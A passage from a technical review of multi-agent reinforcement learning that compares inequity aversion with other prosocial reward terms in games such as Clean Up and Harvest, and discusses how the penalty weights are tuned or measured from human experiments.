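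The gap shrinks only because the critic predicts a higher return from the cleaner's position. If it predicted the same return from both positions, the look-ahead would cancel out and the gap would still be 2.5. If it predicted a higher return from the eater's position, the gap would grow. Mohamed and colleagues believe the look-ahead corrects the misjudgement of cleaners, but they acknowledge they haven't tested this explanation directly.

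The results in Clean Up with a full view of the map are mixed:

| Agents | True rewards | Estimated rewards | Estimated rewards with look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 820 ± 37 | – | 664 ± 213 |
| 5 | 964 ± 107 | about 680 | 1,353 ± 93 |
| 7 | 345 ± 296 | 1,069 ± 116 | 1,006 ± 133 |

(The figure of 680 follows from the statement that the look-ahead doubled the return.) With five agents, the look-ahead made a large difference, and the poorest agent collected 252 apples instead of the 96 it got with true rewards. The estimates alone did worse than true rewards there, so not knowing the others' rewards was no advantage. The look-ahead made no clear difference with seven agents, and true rewards gave a higher average with three. No experiment added the look-ahead to true rewards under a full view, which would have separated the effects of the two changes.

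In Commons Harvest, agents that used estimated rewards and the look-ahead collected 271 apples, compared with 211 for plain PPO. They avoided the fining that ruined inequity-averse agents with true rewards, probably because tuning gave them a smaller α. But their poorest agent got almost nothing, while the poorest plain PPO agent got 28.

The Escape Room results are a reason for some caution about all these comparisons. Inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards reached the optimum in groups of three to twelve, with or without the look-ahead, while ten agents with true rewards earned only 3.8 out of 45. Recognizing a pulled lever or an open door is easy, so the estimates can hardly be more useful than the true rewards. Differences in tuning probably explain much of the gap.

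### Why the penalty belongs in the reward

A designer could also leave the reward unchanged and put the social preference into the update weight, the number (normally the advantage) by which the algorithm multiplies each change to the policy. This works well for a purely benevolent preference, which values other agents' gains, but mostly fails for inequity aversion.

Subtracting the current penalty from the update weight would not change the policy on average, because the penalty does not depend on the action. Suppose an agent is 3 ahead and has two equally likely actions. Subtracting 3β discourages whichever action it takes by the same amount, and because the probabilities must add up to one, the two effects cancel over many updates. A penalty in the reward can change the policy because the advantage includes the penalties of later steps, which are smaller after an action that narrows the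 lead.

Mohamed and colleagues therefore use a different rule. Agent $i$ calculates a score $q_{ij}$ for how much better things went for $j$ than $i$'s critic had expected, and a score $q_{ii}$ for itself. The update weight is

$$\Big(1-\sum_{j\neq i} w_{ij}\Big)\,q_{ii} + \sum_{j\neq i} w_{ij}\,q_{ij},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is $\beta/(N-1)$ if $i$ is ahead of $j$, $-\alpha/(N-1)$ if $i$ is behind $j$, and zero if they are level. With β = 0.5, an agent ahead of all four others gives a weight of 0.5 to its own score and 0.125 to each of theirs. An agent that is behind gives the leader's score a negative weight, so it favours actions after which the leader did badly.

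The rule makes agents that are ahead more considerate, but it doesn't penalize them for being ahead. An agent with a lead of 100 has the same weights as one with a lead of 1, and it gains nothing by giving up the lead. In Escape Room, agents that have all earned nothing are tied, so the rule is identical to plain PPO, which never learns to pull the lever. Inequity-averse agents with this rule stayed at zero in every group size.

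Agents using the rule collected 212 apples in Commons Harvest, matching plain PPO agents. In Clean Up, a group of five collected 590 apples, more than twice as many as plain PPO agents but far fewer than agents with the penalty and the look-ahead in their reward. A group of three collected 689, about the same as the 664 collected by agents with the look-ahead. The rule can therefore help when agents already cooperate some of the time, but it can't get cooperation started.

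### When agents see only part of the map

When Mohamed and colleagues limited the view in Clean Up to 15×15 windows, five inequity-averse agents without memory collected:

| | Without look-ahead | With look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 573 | 0 |
| Estimated rewards | 111 | 0 |

The look-ahead, which had helped so much with a full view, stopped the agents from collecting anything, even when they knew the true rewards. The reward estimates were not to blame. Their correlation with the true rewards was still 0.98 to 0.99, because an agent eating an apple is visible in its own window however small that window is. (The 111 comes from agents that kept the weights chosen for use with the look-ahead, so the difference between 573 and 111 doesn't measure the cost of estimating.)

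Estimating another agent's future reward requires seeing much more of the map than recognizing an apple does. With the full view, every observation includes the river and the whole field, so the critic has learned to value similar observations from its own experience. With a small window, an agent in the field may have to evaluate an observation of only waste and water, which it has rarely or never seen. Suppose two agents both have a smoothed reward of 2.5, and the critic estimates a value of 12 for the window in the field and 2 for the window at the river. With $w$ = 0.25, the agent in the field seems to be about 2.5 ahead. If the low estimate is wrong, that agent is penalized for a lead it doesn't have, and it can reduce the penalty by not eating apples.

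Memory helped somewhat. Agents with the look-ahead and a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, collected about 400 apples. In Commons Harvest with small windows, inequity-averse agents with estimates and the look-ahead did no better than plain PPO.

Agents with the benevolent preference in the update weight did much better. They collected about 1,280 apples in Clean Up, as many as with the full view, and 1,725 with memory. In Commons Harvest they collected 646 without memory, compared with 187 for plain PPO. These agents also use the critic on other agents' windows, but an error there adds noise to the update rather than creating a penalty that an agent can avoid by doing nothing.

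### Apples worth two points

All of this assumes that an apple is worth the same to every agent. In Clean Up, Mohamed and colleagues made apples worth 2 to two of the five agents and 1 to the other three, but kept the weights they had chosen for equal agents. Each agent values every apple at its own rate, so it misjudges the rewards of agents with a different rate. People make a similar mistake, known as the false consensus effect, when they assume that others share their preferences.

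This mistake is convenient for inequity aversion because it makes agents in effect compare numbers of apples. A high-value agent that has eaten ten apples counts 20 for itself and 20 for a neighbour that has also eaten ten, so it sees no gap. With true rewards, it would be 10 ahead. All of a high-value agent's rewards and penalties are twice those of a low-value agent in the same situation, which leaves its best course of action unchanged. For this kind of difference, estimating others' rewards from one's own has the same effect as normalizing them.

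With estimated rewards and the look-ahead, all five agents ate nearly the same number of apples and did similar amounts of cleaning. The high-value agents had about twice the return of the others. The poorest agent earned 224, compared with 117 when agents knew the true rewards.

In the groups that saw the true rewards, the high-value agents also ate about as many apples as the others, although the numbers varied widely between runs. Agents in these groups could see the high-value agents' larger returns and could have let the others eat more, but the tuned penalty for being ahead, β, was apparently too weak to make them respond to the difference in value. The experiment therefore shows that wrong estimates did no harm in a case where agents with correct information ignored it. A harder test would need a β large enough to make agents with true rewards share according to value, but in Clean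 Up a β that large has so far made agents stop eating.

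## How the weights are chosen

Fehr and Schmidt's formula does not set α or β, so the outcome depends on the values the designer chooses. In Clean Up, agents ignore their lead if β is too small and stop eating if it is too large. A positive α gives agents a reason to fine others in Harvest, but a large one can undo cooperation in Escape Room. The studies described so far ended up with values from 0 to 18 for α and from −0.2 to 1.35 for β.

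### Searching for the best group result

The designer usually runs a sweep, training groups of agents with many pairs of weights and keeping the pair that does best. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. They don't list the other values they tried or how those performed, so it is unclear whether cooperation appears across a wide range of weights or only near these two.

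The weight on being behind (5) is 100 times the weight on being ahead (0.05). These weights can't be interpreted as a person's preferences in a one-shot game would be, because agents incur the penalty for the same lead at every step. The main experiments also tested the two penalties separately, so each weight may be the best value for its own penalty, and the pair may not describe the preferences of a single agent.

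A more basic problem with treating the sweep as evidence about people is that it selects weights according to whether they produce cooperation. Hughes and colleagues wanted to build cooperative agents, but they also wanted to understand which individual preferences lead people to cooperate. To show that human-like preferences produce cooperation, they would have had to take the weights from human data, train the agents, and then check whether the group cooperated. The sweep shows that some weights make agents cooperate, which is useful to an engineer, but the conclusion about inequity aversion would have been the same if the best weights had been α = 0 and β = 2.

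### Measuring the weights in people

Fehr and Schmidt based their own weights on ultimatum games. Some responders refuse almost anything short of an equal split, so Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 10% of people have α = 4. They assumed that another 30% accept no less than a third of the money (α = 1), 30% accept no less than a quarter (α = 0.5), and 30% accept anything (α = 0).

Fehr and Schmidt then worked out β from what proposers offer. With those responders, an offer of one third has a 90% chance of acceptance and leaves the proposer two thirds, so it is worth 0.60 on average to a selfish proposer. An offer of four ninths is always accepted but leaves the proposer only 0.56, so a selfish proposer offers a third. Offering four ninths becomes better once β exceeds about 0.235, and an equal split becomes better once β exceeds 0.5. Fehr and Schmidt used the offers made in experiments to assign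 β = 0 to 30% of people, 0.25 to another 30% and 0.6 to the remaining 40%.

This method gives the spread of each weight but can't show which α goes with which β. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann measured both in the same people in *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences* (2010). Their subjects played four games, each with £20 at stake. The lowest offer a subject would accept in an ultimatum game gave α. For β, each subject made a series of choices between a £20–£0 split in their own favour and an equal payment to both, which ranged from £0 to £20 each. Someone who first prefers the equal payment at £11 is indifferent at about £10.50, which gives β = 1 − 10.5/20, or about 0.48.

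After Blanco and colleagues dropped 11 people with inconsistent choices, 61 remained:

| Weight | Range | Share assumed by Fehr and Schmidt | Share found by Blanco and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | below 0.4 | 30% | 31% |
| α | 0.4 to 0.92 | 30% | 33% |
| α | 0.92 to 4.5 | 30% | 23% |
| α | 4.5 or more | 10% | 13% |
| β | below 0.235 | 30% | 29% |
| β | 0.235 to 0.5 | 30% | 15% |
| β | 0.5 or more | 40% | 56% |

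The spread of α was close to what Fehr and Schmidt assumed, while β was somewhat higher. But 23 of the 61 subjects had a β greater than their α, which the original model assumes does not happen, and the two weights were uncorrelated.

The weights also predicted poorly what the same person did in another game. In the public goods game, each pound contributed paid both players £0.70, so anyone with β below 0.3 should have contributed nothing. Only 7 of the 20 people with a β that low did so. The total number who contributed nothing was 17, close to the predicted 20, but 10 of them had a higher β. If a person's weights don't carry over from one simple game to another, there is little reason to expect them to carry over to a simulated orchard.

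*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combines 289 estimates from 40 articles. The average is 0.467 for α, with a 95% interval from 0.302 to 0.642, and 0.331 for β, with a 95% interval from 0.266 to 0.396. After correction for selective publication, the averages are 0.340 for α and 0.400 for β, making β the larger of the two. Of the 140 pairs of estimates, 83 have a β at least as large as α.

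The type of experiment makes a large difference to the unweighted averages:

| Task | Mean α | Mean β |
|---|---|---|
| games in which the other player also acts | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| choices by one person alone | 0.12 | 0.31 |

Nunnari and Pozzi think that estimates of α from games also reflect reciprocity, since a responder who refuses a low offer may be punishing an unkind proposer rather than trying to reduce the difference in payoffs. A designer who uses an α from ultimatum games therefore includes some of this reciprocity in a penalty that does not depend on intentions.

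Newer work suggests that estimates also depend on who the subjects are and whether they are paid real money. About three quarters of the studies in the meta-analysis used college students. Epper, Senn and Fehr (2024), in *Social Preferences Across Subject Pools*, compared students with a representative sample of the general population. About half of the general population was inequality-averse, and the rest was altruistic or selfish. Students showed hardly any aversion to being behind, a difference Epper and colleagues attribute to age and education rather than income. Fehr, Senn and colleagues (2026) found that experiments with hypothetical money overestimate the strength of social preferences and measure it less precisely.

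### What human weights would do in Harvest

The averages from the meta-analysis make it possible to judge how far the 2018 weights are from human ones. Multiplying a human weight by 1 − γλ gives its rough per-step equivalent:

| Weight | Average in people | Per step, γλ = 0.96 | Per step, γλ = 0.975 | Best in the 2018 sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0.467 | 0.019 | 0.012 | 5 |
| β | 0.331 | 0.013 | 0.008 | 0.05 |

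The 2018 β is about four to six times the human average, and the 2018 α is about 270 to 430 times. No plausible decay factor would close the gap for α.

The difference would probably be enough to stop the policing in Harvest. Take the enforcer from the earlier example, level with three bystanders, and let one rival lead it by $g$ apples. A hit leaves the enforcer 1 behind each bystander and $49-g$ ahead of the rival. With α and β in one-shot units, firing pays if

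$$\frac{\alpha\,(g-3)}{4} - \frac{\beta\,(49-g)}{4} > 1.$$

With the 2018 weights and γλ = 0.96, an agent fines its rival once the rival leads by about 3.5 apples. With the average human weights, the rival has to lead by 27 apples. But an agent that eats an apple at every step has a smoothed reward of at most 25, so the average human weights would almost never lead to a fine. Much of the 27-apple threshold comes from β, because the fine is so large that it leaves the punisher far ahead. With β = 0, the threshold drops to about 12 apples.

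The single enforcer of 2018 therefore does not behave like a typical person. A person with α = 4 and β = 0 would fire when another player was four apples ahead. Such people may exist, but they are a small minority.

### A guilt weight from happiness ratings

Social preferences can be measured from people's stated satisfaction as well as from their choices. In *Estimating Social Preferences Using Stated Satisfaction* (2021), Diaz, Houser and colleagues asked people how satisfied they were with payments in which their own amount stayed fixed and another person's varied. The answers supported the Fehr-Schmidt model.

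Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, put a weight based on people's feelings into the rewards of learning agents. They used an existing data set in which 40 participants chose between a safe payment and a lottery with two equally likely prizes. Participants sometimes chose for themselves alone and sometimes for themselves and a partner, and sometimes the partner chose for both. Every few rounds, participants rated their happiness from 0 to 100.

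Mehta and Shah estimated how much each kind of outcome changed these ratings. They defined guilt as the extra drop in happiness after a partner's bad outcome when the participant had made the choice, compared with when the partner had made it. The estimate was 1.118 points. (The paper's subtitle calls the method neurally grounded, and the participants were in a brain scanner, but the weight comes only from the ratings and choices.)

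They then trained pairs of PPO agents on a similar lottery. The agents took turns to decide for both, and the lottery paid out separately to each of them. If the decider chose the lottery and the partner got less than its expected value, the decider's reward fell by a weight $w$ times the shortfall. Four values of $w$ gave:

| $w$ | Where it came from | Safe choices | Average total return |
|---|---|---|---|
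| 0 | selfish agents | 10.1% | 22.7 |
| 0.5 | chosen by hand | 15.0% | 20.4 |
| 1 | chosen by hand | 39.8% | 20.1 |
| 1.118 | happiness ratings | 45.9% | 18.4 |

People chose the safe option 48.4% of the time when they decided for a partner too, and the agents with the measured weight came closest to that rate. Sweeping over weights to maximize total return would have given $w$ = 0. Mehta and Shah instead fixed the weight before comparing the agents with people, which is the right order for testing a claim about human preferences.

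However, the weight is measured too imprecisely to support the result. Its standard error is 7.39, so a 95% interval runs from about −13 to 16 and includes every value in the table. The guilt effect is hardly distinguishable from zero, with a one-sided p-value of 0.44. Mehta and Shah acknowledge this and treat the weight as a prior, a starting assumption about the size of the penalty. They also trained each type of agent with only one random seed, so the difference between 39.8% and 45.9% could be due to chance.

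The units don't match either. The regression gives points of happiness per bad outcome, but the reward term requires a weight in payoff lost per unit of the partner's shortfall. If participants had rated their happiness from 0 to 10, the same feelings would have produced a weight of 0.11, and the agents would presumably have been almost selfish. To convert the estimate, Mehta and Shah would have needed to know how large the partners' losses were and how much happiness participants lost when their own payoff was lower. Fehr-Schmidt weights avoid this problem because both quantities are measured in money.

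Risk aversion could also explain the human choices. Many people prefer a safe payment even when nobody else is involved, and Mehta and Shah don't report how often their participants chose it when playing alone. In risk-neutral agents, the guilt penalty may be substituting for risk aversion.

Even a precise estimate of $w$ would not be an estimate of β, because the penalty doesn't compare the two agents. Suppose the lottery pays 35 or 5, with an expected value of 20:

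| Decider gets | Partner gets | Guilt penalty | Fehr-Schmidt penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| 35 | 5 | 15$w$ | 30β |
| 5 | 35 | 0 | 30α |
| 5 | 5 | 15$w$ | 0 |

When both agents get 5, there is no inequality, but the decider still gets the full guilt penalty. This kind of guilt depends on whether the decider caused harm, which the Fehr-Schmidt formula leaves out.

### Letting the social term evolve

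A designer can also leave the choice to simulated evolution. Wang and colleagues did this in Cleanup and Harvest. They let evolution change the shape of the social term as well as its strength. Each agent's social term came from a tiny neural network,

$$u_i = v_1\max\{0,\ w_1\cdot f_i + b_1\} + v_2\max\{0,\ w_2\cdot f_i + b_2\},$$

where $f_i$ lists the smoothed rewards of all five agents, with agent $i$'s own first. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ have five numbers each, so evolution had 14 numbers to set.

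Agents learn by reinforcement from their extrinsic reward plus $u_i$, with the social term fixed. On a slower time scale, the program compares the candidates' extrinsic reward, averaged over roughly the last thousand episodes. It replaces weak candidates with copies of stronger ones and slightly changes some of the numbers. A new candidate gets 4 million steps of play before it can be replaced, so that its agents have time to learn.

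The slow time scale helps with temporal credit assignment because an episode's total reward includes both the early gain from stripping a patch and the later loss. A social term that discourages stripping therefore scores well, and it gives agents an immediate learning signal.

This works only if selection favours social terms that help the group. Wang and colleagues trained a population of 50 agents and tried several ways of putting five of them together:

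| How agents meet | Social term | Result in Cleanup | Result in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| at random | none | 0 | about 400 |
| at random | one per agent, selected by that agent's return | no better | moderately better |
| with similarly cooperative agents | none | no better | no better |
| with similarly cooperative agents | one per agent, selected by that agent's return | very high | very high |
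| at random | one for the whole group, selected by the group's return | very high | very high |

When agents are matched at random and selected individually, an agent whose social term makes it clean the river gets less reward than the free-riders who benefit from the cleaning. The program then copies the free-riders, and the social terms come to favor selfish behavior.

Matching agents by cooperativeness groups cleaners with other cleaners, so they share the benefits of cleaning. For Cleanup, Wang and colleagues ranked agents by how many steps they had spent cleaning in the last episode. For Harvest, they ranked an agent as more cooperative the further its return fell below the group's average, so an agent that was just bad at finding apples also counted as cooperative. Outside a simulation, there may be no reliable measure of cooperativeness.

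Matching is unnecessary when all agents in an episode share the same social term, because no term can then do well because its agents exploit others with a different one. Social terms are selected by the group's return, while policies are still selected by each agent's own. Sharing the term worked about as well as the hand-set inequity aversion of Hughes and colleagues.

Hughes and colleagues had left open whether inequity aversion would evolve, and the weights of the best networks suggest that something else did. In Cleanup, one of the two output weights, $v_1$ and $v_2$, ended up close to zero, and Wang and colleagues conclude that it was enough for agents to find other agents' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, both output weights were large and had opposite signs. To compare itself with others, an agent has to subtract one smoothed reward from another, which requires numbers of opposite signs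 within $w_1$ or $w_2$, but these numbers tended to be positive in both games. With only positive numbers, the social term depends on how much everyone has earned recently rather than on who is ahead.

In Harvest, such a term can reward the group's earnings up to some level and penalize them beyond it. For example, if $S$ is a weighted sum of everyone's smoothed rewards, $\max\{0, S\} - 2\max\{0, S-10\}$ rises until $S$ reaches 10 and then falls. This would directly discourage the whole group from harvesting too fast, which inequity aversion can't do when all five agents overharvest at the same rate. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that Harvest needed a more complex term to keep others from overharvesting.

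The comparison with inequity aversion is not quite fair, because the network was too small to reproduce the Fehr-Schmidt formula. With five agents, the formula changes slope wherever an agent's reward equals that of one of the other four, and a network with two hidden units can change slope in only two places. The network could still have learned to compare an agent's reward with the average of the others, but apparently didn't. Selection by group return, like a sweep, finds terms that make groups productive but gives no evidence that people have the corresponding preferences.

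### Choosing the mix of agents

A designer also has to decide which agents get the chosen α and β. Hughes and colleagues call the mix of agents an additional hyperparameter and note that it matters most in games with unequal outcomes. In their experiments, one agent averse to being behind was enough in Harvest, while Cleanup needed most of the group to be averse to being ahead.

Fehr and Schmidt's four values of α and three values of β make 12 types of agent, which gives 4,368 possible mixes in a group of five. A full sweep would require training every mix several times.

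Human data could narrow the search, but giving every agent the average weights would not reproduce a human group. The average β of 0.331 is below the 0.4 needed for mutual cooperation in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, so a group of average agents would always defect. In Fehr and Schmidt's distribution, 40% of people have a β of 0.6 and would cooperate with someone they trusted. Fehr and Charness (2025), in *Social Preferences*, conclude from a review of the evidence that a large majority of people have some kind of social preference and a minority are purely selfish, a difference that is lost when every agent has the same weights.

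Fehr and Schmidt used their distribution to predict how often random groups would cooperate. In a public goods game with four players and a return of 0.5 per unit contributed, one player with β below 0.5 is enough to end all contributions. The distribution gives 40% of players a β of 0.6, so the chance that all four have it is 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, and nearly every group should fail to cooperate. In the experiments they reviewed, 73% of subjects contributed nothing in the final round. When Fehr and Gächter let subjects punish each other, about 80% contributed everything in the final round, although the same people had mostly defected without punishment.

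When agents can punish each other, the result depends on whether a group contains an enforcer, meaning someone willing to punish. An enforcer has to care about both kinds of inequality. Suppose this takes an α of at least 1 and a β of 0.6. In Fehr and Schmidt's distribution, 40% of people meet each condition. If they are the same people, 87% of groups of four have at least one enforcer. If the two weights are independent, only 16% of people meet both conditions, and half of the groups have no enforcer. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that the weights are correlated, but Blanco and colleagues and Nunnari and Pozzi found almost no correlation. A designer who wants a human-like population should therefore draw α and β independently and expect many groups to have no enforcer.

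## Comparison with other prosocial reward terms

Inequity aversion is one way to make an agent's reward depend on how others are doing. A simpler way is to raise an agent's reward whenever another agent gains. In a group of two, both methods raise the richer agent's reward when the poorer one gains. But when the richer agent gains, inequity aversion lowers the poorer agent's reward, while the simpler method raises it.

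### Adding the other agent's reward

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, gave an agent a weighted sum of its own reward and its partner's:

$$U_i = (1-p)\,R_i + p\,R_j.$$

An agent with p = 0 is selfish, one with p = 0.5 weights its own and its partner's rewards equally, and one with p = 1 ignores its own. An agent with p of 0.5 or less gives up reward only if this raises their combined reward, but one with p = 0.9 would give up 10 so that its partner could gain 2. Peysakhovich and Lerer used only 0 and 0.5 in their experiments.

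A reward that puts weight p on the partner's reward and 1 − p on the agent's own is a special case of Charness and Rabin's function, in which the partner's weight is the same whether the agent is ahead or behind. In the Fehr-Schmidt formula, it corresponds to β = p and α = −p, so an agent gains when a partner who is already ahead earns more. An agent with α > 0 loses in that situation, and one with α = 0 neither gains nor loses.

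This changes how an agent treats a defector. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with pay-offs 5, 3, 1 and 0, both kinds of agent cooperate with a cooperator once p or β reaches 0.4. Against a defector, a weighted-sum agent gets 5p by cooperating and 1 by defecting. With p = 0.5 it therefore cooperates whatever its partner does, and a selfish partner earns 5 every round by defecting. An inequity-averse agent with β = 0.5 defects against a defector, even if α = 0. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma, and they claim benefits only for Stag Hunts.

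In a Stag Hunt, caring about a partner who may be ahead is an advantage. In their basic game, two hunters get 2 each, a forager always gets 1, and a lone hunter gets an amount that they varied. If a lone hunter gets −2, an agent should hunt if it thinks its partner will hunt with at least this probability:

| Agent | Lowest probability |
|---|---|
| selfish | 0.75 |
| weighted sum, p = 0.5 | 0.38 |
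| inequity-averse, α = 0, β = 0.5 | 0.55 |
| inequity-averse, α = 0.5, β = 0.5 | 0.64 |

Both social terms discourage an agent from leaving its partner to hunt alone. The weighted sum also reduces the agent's own loss from hunting alone, because the partner still gets its food, whereas a positive α increases that loss.

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that in a two-player Stag Hunt, one sufficiently prosocial agent is enough to lead both players to hunt. In their simulations of the basic game, one prosocial agent did almost as well as two. In groups of five, one prosocial agent helped a great deal when it was at the centre of a star-shaped network, but had little influence when every agent played with every other. In a game where the lowest effort determined the group's success, agents coordinated poorly even when all five were prosocial.

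### Aiming for a ratio

In psychology, social value orientation describes how a person prefers to divide resources with others. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) lists competitive people, who want to be as far ahead as possible; prosocial people, who want the largest total; and altruists, who want the most for others.

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea into a target for learning agents. An angle describes how reward is divided between agent $i$ and the average of the others:

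$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right).$$

The angle is 0° if only agent $i$ earns anything, 45° if it earns the same as the average of the others, and 90° if only the others earn. The agent then learns from

$$U_i = r_i - w\,|\theta^{\text{target}} - \theta|,$$

where $w$ sets the strength of the preference. As in inequity aversion, the social term uses smoothed rewards. (The agents that Mohamed and colleagues call by the same name have fixed weights on their own and others' rewards, so theirs is a weighted sum.)

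A target of 45° resembles inequity aversion, but the angle does not measure the size of the gap between rewards. If the others have nothing, an agent is 45° off target whether its smoothed reward is 1 or 10. Further apples therefore do not increase its penalty, whereas the Fehr-Schmidt penalty grows with every apple.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each episode. The agents played Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches.

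| Targets in the population | HarvestPatch: collective return | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: collective return | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| all 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| all 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The agents with a 45° target produced almost nothing in Cleanup, where the inequity-averse agents of 2018 did well. One reason may be that when the other agents have nothing, the penalty for being ahead of them is the same whatever the size of the lead. Another may be that McKee and colleagues tuned $w$ on populations of altruists and then used the same value for all agents.

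The altruistic agents earned much more in total but divided it very unevenly. Most worked for the others, while a few specialized in eating. All five preferred that the others earn and that they themselves earn nothing, but the group could earn only if some agents ate, so those that ate were acting against their own preferences.

McKee and colleagues credit diversity for the better results of the mixed populations, but they trained no uniform population with a target of 75°. An agent with that target aims for the others to earn, on average, 3.7 times as much as it does, so it still has an incentive to earn something itself. This alone might prevent the split into workers and eaters. Among the mixed populations with high average targets, a wider spread of targets went with a slightly higher median return in HarvestPatch but had no significant effect on it in Cleanup.

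The targets did affect individual behaviour. Within a mixed population, agents with higher targets cleaned more, and they more often left for the river while they could still see apples. In HarvestPatch, they were more likely to spare the last apple of a patch.

### Rewarding production and equality together

In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) compared several moral preferences in two-player games. One of them rewards equality directly:

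$$1-\frac{|R_i-R_j|}{R_i+R_j}.$$

One equality reward is 1 if both players earn the same and 0 if one earns everything. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both score 1, so an agent that learned from this reward alone would have no reason to prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

The utility in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* rewards both production and equality. For two agents with non-negative returns, it is

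$$U_i = \left(a\,R_i^{\,k} + (1-a)\,R_j^{\,k}\right)^{1/k}.$$

The number $a$ is the agent's weight on its own return, and $k$ sets how much the agent minds inequality. With k = 1, the formula is the ordinary weighted sum, so the agent is indifferent to inequality. (The paper describes agents with k = 0 as indifferent, which contradicts its formula.) As $k$ falls, a high return for one agent compensates less for a low return for the other. Near k = 0, the utility is a weighted geometric mean, similar to Nash welfare, and for very negative $k$ it approaches the smaller of the two returns. The agents apply the formula to the returns that follow each action, whereas smoothed rewards are computed from past rewards.

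Suppose two agents share a river and a field. If neither cleans, both earn nothing. If the first always cleans, the second eats 12 apples. If they take turns, they lose some time walking and eat 5 each. The formulas give the two agents these values:

| Formula | Neither cleans (0 and 0) | One cleans, one eats (0 and 12) | They take turns (5 and 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gap penalties alone, α = 0.5, β = 0.6 | 0, 0 | −6, −7.2 | 0, 0 |
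| Fehr-Schmidt utility, same weights | 0, 0 | −6, 4.8 | 5, 5 |
| weighted sum, p = 0.5 | 0, 0 | 6, 6 | 5, 5 |
| equality reward | undefined | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| production and equality, a = 0.3, k = 0.2 | 0, 0 | 2.0, 0.03 | 5, 5 |

The gap penalties are zero both when the agents earn nothing and when they take turns and earn 5 each, so only the agents' own rewards make taking turns better. The weighted sum of rewards is highest when one agent takes everything, and even the agent that gets nothing prefers this outcome.

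Under the last formula, taking turns scores highest for both agents and shared poverty has no value. The score never falls when either agent earns more, so an agent has no reason to destroy a richer neighbour's apples. A drawback is that agents with this preference tend not to punish free-riders.

### Results against inequity-averse agents

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* appeared in July 2026 but is formatted for a 2022 conference, so the comparisons are probably older than the date suggests. They used pairs of agents. In a difficult version of Cleanup, the cleaning beam failed half the time. Ten runs of each method gave these averages:

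| Agents learn from | Total reward per step | Equality of reward | Equality of cleaning | Runs in which both clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| production and equality | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 9 |
| inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 2 |
| average reward of both agents | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| own reward only | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0 | 0 |

(Both equality indexes run from 0, when one agent has everything or does all the cleaning, to 1.)

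The inequity-averse agents shared their apples fairly evenly, but usually only one cleaned much. The other agent narrowed the gap mainly by leaving some apples for the cleaner. In the ordinary version of the game, both agents cleaned in six of ten runs with the combined utility and in three of ten with inequity aversion.

These results are weak evidence against the 2018 method, because the inequity-averse agents lacked its reward smoothing and the paper does not state their weights. The settings for the combined utility were chosen in a sweep. A fair test would use smoothed rewards and tune both methods equally.

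In Harvest, the inequity-averse pair earned a total reward of 0.43 per step, compared with 0.49 for the selfish pair, 0.58 for the pair rewarded with the average and 0.72 for the pair using the combined utility. The comparison seems to use a single run of each method. The selfish pair scored 0.99 on equality, higher than any other pair, even though it depleted the orchard.

Further runs in Harvest varied the combined utility's two settings, the weight on the other agent's return and $k$. Increasing the weight prevented the harvest from collapsing during training. Changing $k$ from 1 to −1 made no significant difference, and setting it to −10 helped only somewhat. This fits the earlier point that Harvest agents that strip the orchard at the same speed have little inequality to correct.

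### Who eats and who cleans in Clean Up

Mohamed and colleagues provide a better comparison because they tuned each kind of agent separately. Their benevolent agents receive their own reward plus a weight times the average smoothed reward of the others. This added term is much like the one that evolved in Wang and colleagues' Cleanup experiments.

With five agents in Clean Up, the results were:

| Social term | Information about others | Apples | Poorest agent | Cleaning by the two poorest | Nash welfare |
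|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| benevolence | true rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 96% | 70 |
| benevolence | estimates and look-ahead | about 1,220 | near 0 | 84% | 97 |
| inequity aversion | true rewards | 964 | 96 | at least 71% | 178 |
| inequity aversion | estimates and look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 | 51% | 270 |

In the most productive groups, the richest agent ate a third of the apples and hardly cleaned, while two agents did nearly all the cleaning. The poorest agent earned nothing throughout training. Nash welfare was 70, but it would have been about 116 if the other four agents had shared the 1,530 apples evenly, so returns were very unequal even among those four.

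The inequity-averse agents with estimates and the look-ahead collected about 12% fewer apples than the benevolent groups, and each of the five ate about a fifth of them. They came close to sharing the work equally, although the two poorest did 51% of the cleaning instead of 40%. The 12% difference is uncertain because the 95% intervals are ±289 apples for the benevolent groups and ±93 for the inequity-averse ones.

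These two types of agent differ in both their information and their preferences. But the benevolent agents with estimates and the look-ahead had the same kind of information as the inequity-averse agents and still split into eaters and cleaners, so the even division comes mainly from inequity aversion. With true rewards, inequity aversion also made the division more even, but the agents got 37% fewer apples.

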